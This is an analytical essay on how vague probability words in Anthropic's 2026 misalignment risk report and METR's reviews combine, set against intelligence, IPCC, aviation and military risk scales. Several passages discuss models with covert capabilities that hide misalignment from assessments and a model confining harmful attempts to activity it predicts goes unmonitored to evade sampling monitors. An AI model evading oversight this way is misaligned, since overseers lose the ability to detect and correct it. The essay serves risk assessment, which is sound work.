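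thezvi, whose name is Zvi Mowshowitz, also disagreed with the rating itself. He thought that "very low" would be misleading at best, partly because Anthropic rated one component of the risk "low" on its own. "Low" was the least he would accept, and he leaned towards "medium". He had expected stronger arguments, so reading Anthropic's case made him slightly less confident that the risk was low.

It's hard to know how far apart thezvi and Anthropic are. He doesn't think a strict definition separates "very low", "low" and "medium", which makes the conclusion "kind of vibey". He also thinks catastrophic harm in the near term is "clearly still unlikely". He and Anthropic could have the same probability in mind and use different words for it, or their estimates could differ by a factor of ten.

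### Why did METR agree with "low"?

METR, the nonprofit evaluator, reviewed the misalignment chapter in October and agreed with "low" as a best guess (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on the effectiveness of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one.

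This was a fairly light review. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples missing from the public version. Those examples made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have redacted the review or blocked its publication but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

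The reasons for a "low" rating matter because they affect whether it should change when a more capable model arrives. In an invented example, two reviewers estimate the chance that a model tries to do serious harm, the chance that it is capable of doing so, and the chance that the safeguards fail to stop it. They multiply these chances to get the risk.

| | Tries | Is capable | Safeguards fail | Risk |
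|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer, present model | 1% | 50% | 20% | 0.1% |
| Second reviewer, present model | 20% | 1% | 50% | 0.1% |
| First reviewer, fully capable model | 1% | 100% | 20% | 0.2% |
| Second reviewer, fully capable model | 20% | 100% | 50% | 10% |

Both reviewers would give the present model the same rating, the first mostly because it behaves well and the second mostly because its abilities are limited. When a fully capable model replaces it, the first reviewer's estimate doubles and the second's rises a hundredfold. Anthropic and METR probably differ less than this, since Anthropic also relied partly on limits to what its models can do in secret. But METR's agreement in October was still a weaker reason to expect the next model to be safe than the shared word suggests.

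METR did separate likelihood from confidence. Its best guess was that the risk was "low", but it judged the evidence to be poor. In a section heading of *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz reported both that METR questioned the methodology and that it affirmed the risk was low. A summary that mentioned only the low risk would have made METR's review sound like an endorsement of Anthropic's case.

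### METR's two reviews of automated research

In May, METR had likewise accepted Anthropic's February rating for automated research but not the case for it.

Much of the criticism concerned Anthropic's survey of 16 technical staff. METR thought the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse, and its earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Apart from the survey, METR objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it completely.

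METR had gained much greater access to Anthropic's private data by the time it published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) in November. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was "low", but thought it "plausible" that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, the point at which AI makes research progress twice as fast as it would be without AI. Anthropic held that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

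In May, METR and Anthropic disagreed about whether the evidence supported the rating. In November, they also differed about whether the models might have reached a threshold that triggers additional safeguards. Readers can't see that difference from the word "low", which both used, or tell how large it is from the word "plausible".

Outsiders can't settle the question from the evidence. A companion paper, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. It adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it.

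It isn't clear whether Anthropic's rating for automated research went up. In February, it used both "very low" and "low" for this risk, so the "low" in August could be an increase or just a more consistent choice of word.

### The August verdict in two other styles

An intelligence agency and the IPCC would each have expressed a change like August's differently. Suppose Anthropic's best estimate of the risk over the next year was 3% in both February and August, but its range widened from 2–4% to 1–9%. These numbers are invented, as are the confidence levels below.

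In the American intelligence style, the August verdict might read:

> There is a remote chance (1 to 5%) that misaligned actions by our current models will contribute to a catastrophe within a year. This estimate has not changed since February, but our confidence in it has fallen from high to moderate because our models behaved unexpectedly in recent cybersecurity tests.

In the IPCC's style, it might read:

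> Misaligned actions by our current models are very unlikely (0 to 10%) to contribute to a catastrophe within a year (medium evidence, medium agreement, medium confidence). In February, we judged this extremely unlikely (0 to 5%, high confidence).

Readers of the intelligence version would learn that the estimate had stayed the same but confidence in it had fallen, which they couldn't learn from "low". They wouldn't learn that the risk might now be as high as 9%.

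Readers of the IPCC version would see that the upper limit had risen and would learn from "medium agreement" that the staff were not unanimous. But they couldn't be sure why the likelihood term had changed. If the best estimate had risen from 3% to 8%, "very unlikely (0 to 10%)" would still have applied. In the intelligence version, that rise would have changed the term from "remote" to "very unlikely (5 to 20%)", and readers would have known that the estimate itself had gone up.

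Neither "very low" nor "low" shows the difference that METR's October review identified. To show it, Anthropic would have to state its main reason for thinking a catastrophe is unlikely, such as "We rely more on the models' limited abilities than on our safeguards."

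## What follows when several "unlikely" claims are combined?

Anthropic based its August 2026 rating for misalignment on eight claims, nearly all of which contain a probability word or a risk word. To check the final rating of "low", a reader must combine those words. The result depends on what numbers the words stand for and how much the claims rely on the same evidence.

### The claims and the formula

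According to thezvi, Anthropic defines the risk as the total catastrophic harm expected from misaligned computations after safeguards are applied. A computation is misaligned if it can affect what the model does and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Anthropic's published principles for Claude.

Anthropic treats deliberately engineered misalignment separately and divides the rest into three types. The first is known misalignment, which the company has reason to think exists. The other two are pervasive unknown misalignment, which appears across a broad range of inputs, and context-dependent unknown misalignment, which appears only in conditions narrow enough for training and tests to miss. Misalignment is "severe" if it could contribute to one of the report's eight pathways to catastrophe.

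Anthropic words the eight claims as follows:

| Claim | Subject | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models have strong covert capabilities (they can undermine oversight without leaving evidence) | "unlikely" |
| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment | "low" |
| 3 | Unknown severe pervasive misalignment | "very unlikely" |
| 4 | Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment | "low" |
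| 5 | Catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | "likely to be mitigated" |
| 6 | Catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | "somewhat likely to be mitigated" |
| 7 | The list of threats | "sufficient" |
| 8 | Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment | "low" |

For each of the three types, the risk is a product:

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm not mitigated

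If a type of misalignment had a 10% chance of occurring and would kill 1,000 people without safeguards, and safeguards would prevent 60% of those deaths, the expected death toll would be 0.10 × 1,000 × 0.40 = 40.

The eight claims don't fit this formula neatly. For known misalignment, the first factor is high because Anthropic has already seen examples, so a low overall risk depends on the other two. For context-dependent misalignment, Claim 4 covers the first two factors together. For pervasive misalignment, Claim 3 covers the first factor and Claim 6 the last, but none of the eight claims gives a likelihood for the second factor, harm.

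### Multiplying two phrases

Suppose a reader takes "very unlikely" in Claim 3 to mean a 1 to 20% chance, and "somewhat likely to be mitigated" in Claim 6 to mean that safeguards would leave 30 to 50% of the harm. These numbers are illustrative, not Anthropic's. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that pervasive misalignment would cause exactly one catastrophe if nothing stopped it.

| | Lowest reading | Highest reading |
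|---|---|---|
| Probability that it occurs | 1% | 20% |
| Share of the harm left | 30% | 50% |
| Product | 0.3% | 10% |

The highest product is about 33 times the lowest. "Very unlikely" accounts for a factor of 20 and the phrase about mitigation for only 1.7, so Anthropic would help this reader far more by defining "very unlikely" than by defining the other phrase. The range of 1 to 20% matches the middle 80% of answers for "highly unlikely" in Kucharski's quiz, so it isn't extreme.

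The wording of Claim 6 also leaves open what "mitigated" means. "Somewhat likely" gives a probability, but the formula needs a share of the harm. If the safeguards have a 60% chance of working and prevent all the harm when they work, 40% of the harm remains on average. If they prevent only half of it when they work, 70% remains on average (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5).

The factors don't have to be independent, but the writer must estimate the last one for a world in which the misalignment exists and Anthropic's tests have already missed it. thezvi rejects Claim 6 because a company is unlikely to have mitigated something it hasn't detected, though he grants that "somewhat likely" is a modest claim. If safeguards would leave 90% of the harm, the product would range from 0.9% to 18%.

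Anthropic then has to add five parts together: the three types, engineered misalignment, and anything outside the eight pathways. If "very low" meant below 0.5% and each part was 0.4%, every part would be "very low" but the total would be 2%. The "low" in Claim 8 is also enough by itself to keep the total from being "very low".

### Four "likely" steps in a row

Multiplying the probabilities of several "likely" steps can also give an unlikely result. In part of Claim 5, Anthropic says that reversible harm from models working inside the company is "likely to be mitigated". The argument has four steps. A misaligned model would probably make many attempts, many of them would probably happen where Anthropic monitors its models, the company would probably detect at least one, and it would then probably prevent the harm.

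ODNI defines "likely" as 55 to 80%. If each step has a probability in that range, given that the earlier steps have happened, the chance that all four happen is between 0.55⁴ and 0.80⁴, or 9 to 41%. Mitigation is then "unlikely" at best on the same scale. For the chance of mitigation to reach 55%, each step would need a probability of about 86%, which ODNI calls "very likely". Anthropic may well think its steps are that probable, but readers can't tell that from the word "likely".

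For the detection step, thezvi reports that one of Anthropic's monitors checks a 25% sample of potentially impactful actions from the most common coding tools. If a model made ten harmful attempts of this kind, and each had an independent 25% chance of being sampled, the chance that at least one was sampled would be 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%.

That figure holds only if the model can't predict which activity goes unmonitored. Anthropic acknowledges that a model with enough awareness of its situation could in principle predict some of it. If the model confined its attempts to that activity, the monitor would catch none of them, whether there were ten or a hundred. Even a sampled attempt may go undetected, because a later filter that removes false alarms also removed most of the genuine problems in two cases.

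### How four weaker claims become "very unlikely"

Claim 3 has a different structure. Its four subclaims are separate reasons to doubt the same thing, so multiplying their probabilities together would be wrong. The usual method is to convert each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p), and multiply the odds. The readings below are again illustrative:

| Subclaim | Evidence | Wording | Reading | Odds |
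|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | Experience with earlier Anthropic models | "unlikely" | 20% | 0.25 |
| 3.2 | Experiments with training designed to produce misalignment | "somewhat unlikely" | 30% | 0.43 |
| 3.3 | The training that the current models received | "somewhat unlikely" | 30% | 0.43 |
| 3.4 | Anthropic's alignment assessment of the current models | "unlikely" | 20% | 0.25 |

Suppose a reader starts with even odds (50%) that the models have severe pervasive misalignment, and each line of evidence alone would move the reader to the figure in the table. Odds of 0.25 then mean that the evidence is four times as probable without the misalignment as with it. If the four lines are independent, the combined odds are 0.25 × 0.43 × 0.43 × 0.25, or about 0.0115. The corresponding probability is 0.0115 / 1.0115, or about 1.1%.

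Now suppose all four subclaims rest on the same evidence, such as one set of tests that four people have interpreted slightly differently. The last three interpretations add no new evidence, so the probability stays between 20 and 30%, which ODNI would call "unlikely". On these readings, Anthropic's "very unlikely" is reasonable only if the subclaims have at least partly separate evidence.

The starting point matters as much as independence. Evidence that leaves a reader at 20% is reassuring if the reader began at 50%, but alarming if the reader began at 10%. To allow for this, divide the product of the four odds by the starting odds three times, because each of the four figures already includes the starting odds and they should count only once. With the same four readings and independent evidence, the results are:

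| Starting probability | Combined probability |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.1% |
| 30% | 13% |
| 20% | 42% |
| 10% | 89% |

Anthropic clearly doesn't mean that its evidence makes misalignment more probable. A reader who starts at 10% should conclude that the illustrative readings are too high, or that each subclaim is an overall judgement rather than the effect of one line of evidence. If each judgement already accounts for all the evidence, multiplying the odds would count the same evidence four times.

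### Are Anthropic's subclaims independent?

The claims are partly independent. Experiments with deliberately misaligned models are separate from the assessment of current models, and either could have turned out badly without the other. But the claims share the assumption that Anthropic can detect misalignment. A model with strong covert capabilities could hide its misalignment during the assessment, and earlier models could have hidden theirs too.

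Anthropic acknowledges this overlap. As thezvi reports, it notes that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. The first limitation it lists is that "models might have stronger covert capabilities than we believe". Jurkovic and colleagues had a related doubt about whether Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

A rough calculation shows how much one shared assumption can matter. Suppose that after all the tests there is still a 20% chance that the models have strong covert capabilities. If they don't, the four lines of evidence are independent and the probability of pervasive misalignment is 1.1%. If they do, the four lines provide no evidence and the probability stays at 50%. The overall figure is then 0.8 × 1.1% + 0.2 × 50%, or about 11%, ten times the figure for independent evidence. Even with only a 5% chance of strong covert capabilities, the overall figure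 would be 3.6%.

Nearly all of that 11% comes from the case in which Claim 1 is false. Even if more experiments of the same kind cut the 1.1% to 0.1%, the total would still be about 10%. Anthropic would lower the total much more by finding better evidence for Claim 1.

thezvi agrees with Claim 3 itself, because he thinks people would probably have noticed a pervasive problem. He is less happy with the supporting arguments, partly because an outsider can't easily evaluate several of them. An outsider who can't evaluate the arguments also can't tell how much they overlap.

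### Why two "likely" forecasts can become "very likely"

Most readers will combine probability words without calculating odds. *Combining Probability Forecasts* (Mislavsky and Gaertig, 2022) reports eight studies, with 7,334 participants, of how people combine forecasts. People usually average two advisers' forecasts if they are given as numbers. They are more likely to "count" forecasts given in words, which means that they end up closer to certainty than either adviser.

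In one scenario from *Combining verbal forecasts* (Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre, 2022), two advisers predicted whether a hypothetical stock would rise. When both put the chance at "60% to 69%", most people thought that range was the right forecast. When both instead called a rise "rather likely", many people concluded that it was "quite likely" or even "very likely". Similarly, people who heard two forecasts of 30 to 39% tended to stay in that range, while those who heard "rather unlikely" twice moved towards "quite unlikely".

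It isn't clear why people do this. Chicago Booth's *More People Will Buy Insurance If You Reframe the Odds* reports that the researchers tested several explanations and found no strong support for any of them. People probably didn't think a second verbal forecast contained more new information than a second numerical one.

Teigen and colleagues attribute the direction of the shift to the directionality of the phrase. They found that it doesn't depend on whether the probability is high or low. If they are right, four statements that a catastrophe is "unlikely" would make readers less worried, while four statements that there is "a small chance" of one might make them more worried, even if every statement meant 5%.

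Averaging and counting can each be correct, depending on whether the estimates rest on the same evidence. If two doctors look at the same X-ray and each puts the chance of a fracture at 60%, the second opinion mostly confirms that the first doctor read the X-ray sensibly, so the patient should average the estimates and stay near 60%. If one doctor has only the X-ray and the other has only examined the wrist, they have separate evidence, and the patient should count both opinions. Starting from even odds, the combined odds are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, or a probability of about 69%. The same reasoning applies if the doctors use words instead of numbers.

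People don't seem to be good at noticing which case they are in. Strueder and Windschitl note that past research, mostly with numerical forecasts, has often found that people take little account of how independent their advisers are.

The method of averaging can matter even when forecasts share the same evidence. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a forum post, describes a case in which exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25%. The ordinary average gives each event one-third. Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives each 32.5%, so the three figures no longer add up to 100%. The choice makes more difference for rare events. If two of a developer's staff put a risk at 0.1% and 10%, the ordinary average is about 5%, but averaging the log odds gives about 1%.

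The experiments used advisers, not subclaims in a long technical argument, so applying them to Anthropic's report is an inference. If the habits carry over, readers who see "unlikely", "somewhat unlikely", "somewhat unlikely" and "unlikely" will find "very unlikely" a natural conclusion whether or not the evidence is independent, while readers who see 20, 30, 30 and 20% will tend to average them to 25% and question the "very unlikely" conclusion. Questioning it would be reasonable if the subclaims shared their evidence, but not if the evidence was independent.

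### Should anyone multiply these words?

A defender of Anthropic could object that its claims are ordinary prose, not meant to be multiplied. "Somewhat likely" expresses a rough judgement, and the product of two rough judgements can look much more exact than either. Long chains are also easy to abuse, because anyone can make a risk look small by splitting it into ten steps and giving each a 50% chance. That gives 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%, even when the later steps are almost certain once the first has happened. thezvi accepts the formula as true by definition but doubts that it is useful, because he doesn't know how anyone would add up the expected harm from individual computations.

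These are good reasons to distrust a precise answer. But the formula is Anthropic's own, and Anthropic introduced its risk reports as documents that "quantify risk across all our deployed models". It also had to combine the claims to reach a rating. If nobody combines them with numbers, authors and readers will combine them by intuition, and the experiments suggest that their intuition will depend on whether the forecasts are in words or numbers.

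A range of 0.3 to 10% is too wide for deciding whether a model is safe enough to use. But it does show which phrase causes most of the vagueness, and it lets a critic who disagrees with one factor work out how much the disagreement matters.

A published scale would make such checks easier. "Somewhat likely" isn't on ODNI's scale, so a writer using it might have to choose "likely", meaning 55 to 80%, which would leave 20 to 45% of the harm. With "very unlikely" at 5 to 20%, the product would range from 1 to 9%, so the top of the range would be 9 times the bottom instead of 33 times. The writer would also see before publication that a conclusion requiring four "likely" steps isn't itself "likely".

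A probability scale can't be used to show that the evidence is independent, though. The 1.1% and the 20 to 30% for Claim 3 came from the same four readings. To help readers choose between them, a developer would have to list the evidence behind each subclaim, identify any assumption that several subclaims share, and give a second estimate for the case where that assumption is false. For Anthropic, that would mean estimating the probability of severe pervasive misalignment if its models can hide what they are doing.

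## Are existing scales fine enough for rare catastrophes?

A one-in-a-hundred catastrophe is 10,000 times as likely as a one-in-a-million one, but three of the four official scales below use a single term for both. The scales come from American intelligence, British intelligence, the IPCC and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses food risks for the European Union. EFSA's scale is in its *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* (2018).

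| Scale | Lowest term | Band | Next term | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US intelligence | Almost no chance; remote | 1–5% | Very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% |
| UK intelligence | Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% | Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
| IPCC | Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Extremely unlikely (occasional) | 0–5% |
| EFSA | Almost impossible | 0–1% | Extremely unlikely | 1–5% |

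An IPCC author could call both a 1% chance and a one-in-a-million chance "exceptionally unlikely", and on the UK government's scale both are a "remote chance". The ODNI scale has no term for a chance below 1%, so an American analyst who thinks the chance is 1 in 1,000 must either overstate it at least tenfold or go outside the scale.

EFSA adapted its scale from the IPCC's and removed the overlaps, so "extremely unlikely" on EFSA's scale implies a probability of at least 1%. But EFSA didn't divide the range below 1% any further. IPCC authors can avoid the problem by not using the terms, and Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer an explicit range of probabilities when authors have enough information to give one.

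Some AI developers' estimates already fall in this region. Anthropic's three August estimates for a new biological or chemical weapon are 1 to 10% for an attempt by a given group, 1 to 10% for success, and 5 to 20% per decade for use or release. Multiplying them gives a range from 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 500. The top of this range is 400 times the bottom, yet all of it is "exceptionally unlikely" on the IPCC's scale.

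### Scales for rare disasters

Engineers and emergency planners often have to compare dangers that are all improbable, so they use scales on which each band is a fixed multiple of the one below, often ten or more. One band might run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, and the next from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

In American aviation, most bands span two orders of magnitude. Under the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration for manufacturers of large aircraft, a failure must be less probable the more serious it is:

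| Term | Average probability per flight hour | Most serious failure permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Probable | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Minor, such as slightly more work for the crew |
| Remote | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000 | Major, such as significantly smaller safety margins |
| Extremely remote | 1 in a billion to 1 in 10 million | Hazardous, such as serious or fatal injuries to a few people |
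| Extremely improbable | 1 in a billion or less | Catastrophic, meaning at least two deaths and usually the loss of the aircraft |

The figure of one in a billion goes back to the 1960s, when British regulators were deciding how safe Concorde had to be. They thought severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that roughly 10% of these came from faults in the aircraft's systems. They therefore wanted such faults to cause fewer than one severe accident per 10 million flight hours. To avoid adding up every possible fault, they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 potentially catastrophic ones and gave each an equal share of one in a billion per flight hour.

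AI developers could also set a limit on the total risk of catastrophe and divide it among the pathways that could lead to one. A company willing to accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe a year, and that had identified eight pathways, could aim to keep each below 1 in 8,000 a year.

The US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E*, a safety standard for military equipment, has six probability levels, from "frequent" to "eliminated". It generally uses "improbable" for probabilities below one in a million, whereas ODNI uses the same word for 20 to 45%. Slides from the NDIA, an association of American defence companies, list the previous edition's numerical bands. "Occasional" covered 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, but "remote" covered 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000, because the committee didn't have enough levels to give each order of magnitude its own.

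The military standard also combines probability with severity to give a risk level of "high", "serious", "medium" or "low". A hazard that could kill even one person is at least a "medium" risk, however improbable, unless the designers eliminate it. Someone used to this standard might be surprised to see an AI developer describe the risk of a catastrophe as "low". The *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* asks food safety assessors to replace or define words such as "negligible" and "safe", which imply a decision about how much risk is acceptable.

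The United Kingdom's National Risk Register, which covers emergencies such as severe weather and terrorist attacks, has five likelihood scores. The highest starts at only 25% because all the risks in the register are fairly improbable, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023). Each score covers probabilities five times as high as the score below, which puts the other boundaries at about 5%, 1% and 0.2%. Two of the five scores are therefore for probabilities below 1%.

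A 1 in 1,000 chance and a one-in-a-million chance would both get the lowest score, but planners may leave out the second. According to a government document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), they can exclude a scenario if its chance over the next one to two years is below 1 in 100,000, and they can exclude a risk if there isn't enough evidence to assess it. If a catastrophe is missing from the assessment, readers can't tell whether planners judged it extremely improbable or lacked the evidence to assess it.

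### How can anyone support a figure of one in a billion?

By the 3/n rule for clean trials, testers would need about three billion flight hours without a failure to show directly that the probability of failure was below one in a billion per hour. Aircraft manufacturers avoid this by designing systems so that a catastrophe requires several parts to fail together. If two independent parts each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion. To support the figure for one part, testers would need about 300,000 hours without a failure, for example from running 100 copies for 3,000 hours each.

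The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. If a manufacturer can't show that a set of failures is independent, the FAA treats the set as a single failure. In general, a single failure must not be able to cause a catastrophe, however rare that failure is.

AI developers would struggle to make this kind of calculation. They can measure how often a filter misses a known type of dangerous request, but they have no past catastrophes to count and no agreed list of the component failures that would combine to cause one. Their safeguards may also fail together. Suppose two safeguards each miss 1 in 1,000 attacks. If their failures are independent, an attack gets past both one time in a million. If they miss the same attacks, perhaps because both are AI systems with similar training, it gets past both one time in 1,000. Attackers will look for these shared weaknesses, a problem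 that doesn't arise when aircraft parts wear out.

Even in aviation, regulators don't assign probabilities to some of the problems that matter most for AI. The FAA doesn't consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew errors, and it excludes sabotage from the external events that manufacturers must consider. It also accepts that nobody can test some complex systems exhaustively, and relies on disciplined development methods to reduce mistakes in them.

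If experience indicates that a catastrophic failure can happen, the FAA won't accept a calculated probability of one in a billion as proof that it is "extremely improbable". When a new kind of system lacks adequate data, manufacturers should build in extra caution and relax it only as data from real flights comes in. AI developers could follow the same rule without calculating tiny probabilities.

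### Per hour, per model or for the whole industry?

ODNI defines "probable" as 55 to 80%, but a "probable" failure in aviation happens at most about once in 1,000 flight hours. Most of this difference comes from the unit of exposure, the amount of activity a probability covers. If an aircraft flies 50,000 hours in its life, a failure with a probability of 1 in 10,000 per hour will happen to it about five times on average.

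If 1,000 aircraft each fly 50,000 hours, the fleet flies 50 million hours in total. A failure with a probability of one in a billion per hour then has about a 5% chance of happening during the fleet's lifetime. Aviation classes this failure as "extremely improbable" based on its hourly probability, but an intelligence analyst would only call the chance of it happening over the fleet's lifetime "remote".

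The US Department of Defense therefore defines each term twice, once for a single item and once for a whole fleet. A "remote" accident is unlikely to happen to any particular item but "can reasonably be expected to occur" across the fleet.

The probability of an AI catastrophe could be given per conversation, per model, per developer or for the whole industry, and all but the first also need a period of time. A failure that happens in only one conversation in a billion will still happen about every ten days if people have 100 million conversations with the model every day. A company that releases four models a year, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, has a yearly chance of about 1 in 250.

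The choice of unit makes a large difference even when every yearly figure looks tiny. Suppose each of five developers has the same chance p of causing a catastrophe each year, and all the chances are independent. Ten years then contain 50 developer-years, so the chance of at least one catastrophe in that time is 1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰.

| Yearly chance at each developer | One developer, one year | Five developers, one year | Five developers, ten years |
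|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.001% | 0.005% | 0.05% |

On the IPCC's scale, both yearly figures for a single developer count as "exceptionally unlikely". But over ten years, the industry would have about a 1 in 20 chance of a catastrophe in the first case and a 1 in 2,000 chance in the second. A government that read "exceptionally unlikely" in five companies' reports couldn't tell which of these risks it faced.

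The developers' risks may not be independent, since companies often use similar methods. In the extreme case, a shared flaw would cause catastrophes at all five developers or at none in any given year. The chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years would then be 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1%, instead of 4.9%. The calculation also assumes that the yearly chance stays the same for a decade, which is doubtful when models are improving quickly.

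Anthropic's estimates for new weapons describe a single group. If 100 groups were in the same position and acted independently, the chance that at least one would use or release such a weapon within a decade would be between 0.05% and 18%, and the top of that range is well outside "exceptionally unlikely".

### Do readers understand very small probabilities?

Everyday phrases don't seem to express low enough probabilities for rare catastrophes. Most respondents to Kucharski's quiz took "almost no chance" to mean between 1% and 10%, and even 1% is 10,000 times as high as one in a million.

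There is little direct evidence about smaller probabilities, since most of the experiments asked for percentages and people tend to give round ones. The experiments also used everyday or official phrases, not engineers' terms such as "extremely remote". Ordinary readers would probably guess that "extremely remote" means less probable than "remote", but would have no reason to guess that it means 100 times less probable.

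"One in a million" may also be misunderstood, because people use it loosely to mean "practically never". The military's one-in-a-million limit may itself have started as a figure of speech. The NDIA slides trace it to the munitions world, where the number seemed "unapproachable", as in the exclamation "Not one in a million!"

Professionals can also make mistakes when they write small probabilities as numbers. The document from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry gives the limit for leaving out a risk as "less than a 1 in 100,000 chance (0.00001 %)". The correct percentage is 0.001%, and 0.00001% is 1 in 10 million. Somebody probably wrote 1 in 100,000 as a decimal and then added a percent sign. One slip doesn't show how common such errors are, but a reader who saw only the percentage would have been wrong by a factor of 100. Writers can avoid this by stating every risk out of the same number, such as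 "10 in a million" and "1,000 in a million", which also makes risks easier to compare.

### Do fine bands imply knowledge that nobody has?

If nobody can tell whether the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, a scale that separates the two might only make guesses look scientific. The UK government has a similar worry about putting numbers on intelligence judgements.

The objection is most convincing for the smallest probabilities, because the chance that the reasoning is wrong can easily exceed the probability it produces. Suppose a developer calculates a one-in-a-million yearly chance of catastrophe but admits a 1% chance that it has badly misunderstood its model, in which case the yearly chance would be 1%. This possibility alone adds 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000, which is 100 times the calculated figure. The developer could honestly claim one in a million only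 if it were almost certain that its reasoning was sound.

However, assessors using a scale with fine bands don't have to choose just one. The *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* allows them to select several bands, or to give a range of their own that doesn't match the bands. Those who feel very unsure can start with the whole scale and cross out the bands they don't find credible. If they can't cross out any, they should report the question as inconclusive. If experts feel that their numerical judgements are too precise, EFSA says they should adjust them.

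An AI developer could do the same. If its staff think the yearly chance is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100, they can select the three tenfold bands in that range. "Exceptionally unlikely" would also be true, but readers wouldn't learn that the staff take a chance of nearly 1 in 100 seriously. Staff who can't estimate a lower limit could give only an upper one, such as "below 1 in 100 a year". The upper limit is usually more important, and they would need much less evidence for this one than for a claim of one in a million.

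EFSA's scale expresses how sure assessors are, and they aren't supposed to use it for how often a harm occurs. An AI developer that kept the two apart might write, "It is very likely (90 to 95%) that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is below 1 in 10,000." This combines an ordinary probability word with a very small number, but leaves a 5 to 10% chance that the true figure is higher. If the yearly chance in that case were 1 in 100, it would add between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 1,000 to the overall yearly risk, so readers would need the developer's estimate for that case too.

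## What would a standard scale for AI risk reports contain?

AI developers have no official scale to follow. The main laws and international reports on advanced AI either don't require probability words or use them without defining them.

### What do laws and international reports require?

The European Union comes closest to requiring a probability. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) asks the developers of the most capable models to estimate the probability and severity of each large-scale risk. Developers may give the estimate as a score such as "moderate", as a pair of ratings such as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high", or as a numerical range. The Code's glossary defines "appropriate", "including" and "near miss", but not "unlikely". One developer could write "unlikely" for a 2% risk and another for a 30% risk, and both would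 be following the Code.

The Code doesn't require a confidence rating either, though some of its rules come close. Developers must explain their uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use a model. They must also allow a safety margin based on factors including the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". That accuracy will be hard to measure if developers described the risk only as "low" in earlier assessments.

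Following the Code is voluntary, but AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) explains that companies have a strong incentive to do so, because regulators will presume that those who follow it comply with the EU's AI Act. It also notes that companies still decide for themselves how to categorise levels of risk.

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments with each new model. Developers needn't give a probability or a level of confidence, but they must describe how they approach incorporating national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices" into their safety frameworks. A scale from a recognised standards body could therefore appear in Californian risk reports without a new law.

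The international scientific reports have much the same problem as the developers' documents. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says in its summary that it is "plausible" that AI progress up to 2030 could slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. At most one of these outcomes can be more probable than not, so "plausible" can't mean "probable" here, but it could mean 5% or 40%.

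The summary and introduction also describe the same event in three ways. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025. According to one passage, they did so because tests "could not rule out" that the models could help novices develop weapons. In another, the companies "could not exclude" this, and in a third they were "unable to confidently rule out" the possibility. The third wording suggests that a company might have ruled it out, but not confidently. Neither section explains whether the difference is intentional.

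The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) warns in its executive summary that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". In the National Intelligence Council's vocabulary, "may" would mean that the panel couldn't assess the likelihood. Other readers could take it to mean anything from a remote chance to an even chance. The shorter thematic briefs that the panel plans to publish would be a good place to introduce a scale.

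Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the United Nations panel and helped lead the drafting of the European Code, so he could suggest the same vocabulary to all three groups.

### Who has proposed a scale?

The most direct proposal comes from Egg Syntax, a pseudonymous writer on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. In *AIS terminology proposal* (2024), Egg Syntax argues that AI safety researchers should adopt standard terms for probability ranges, especially when they discuss risk estimates in public. The writer suggests the IPCC's terms as a reasonable default, partly because climate scientists have already had to explain uncertainty to people who aren't used to numerical probabilities.

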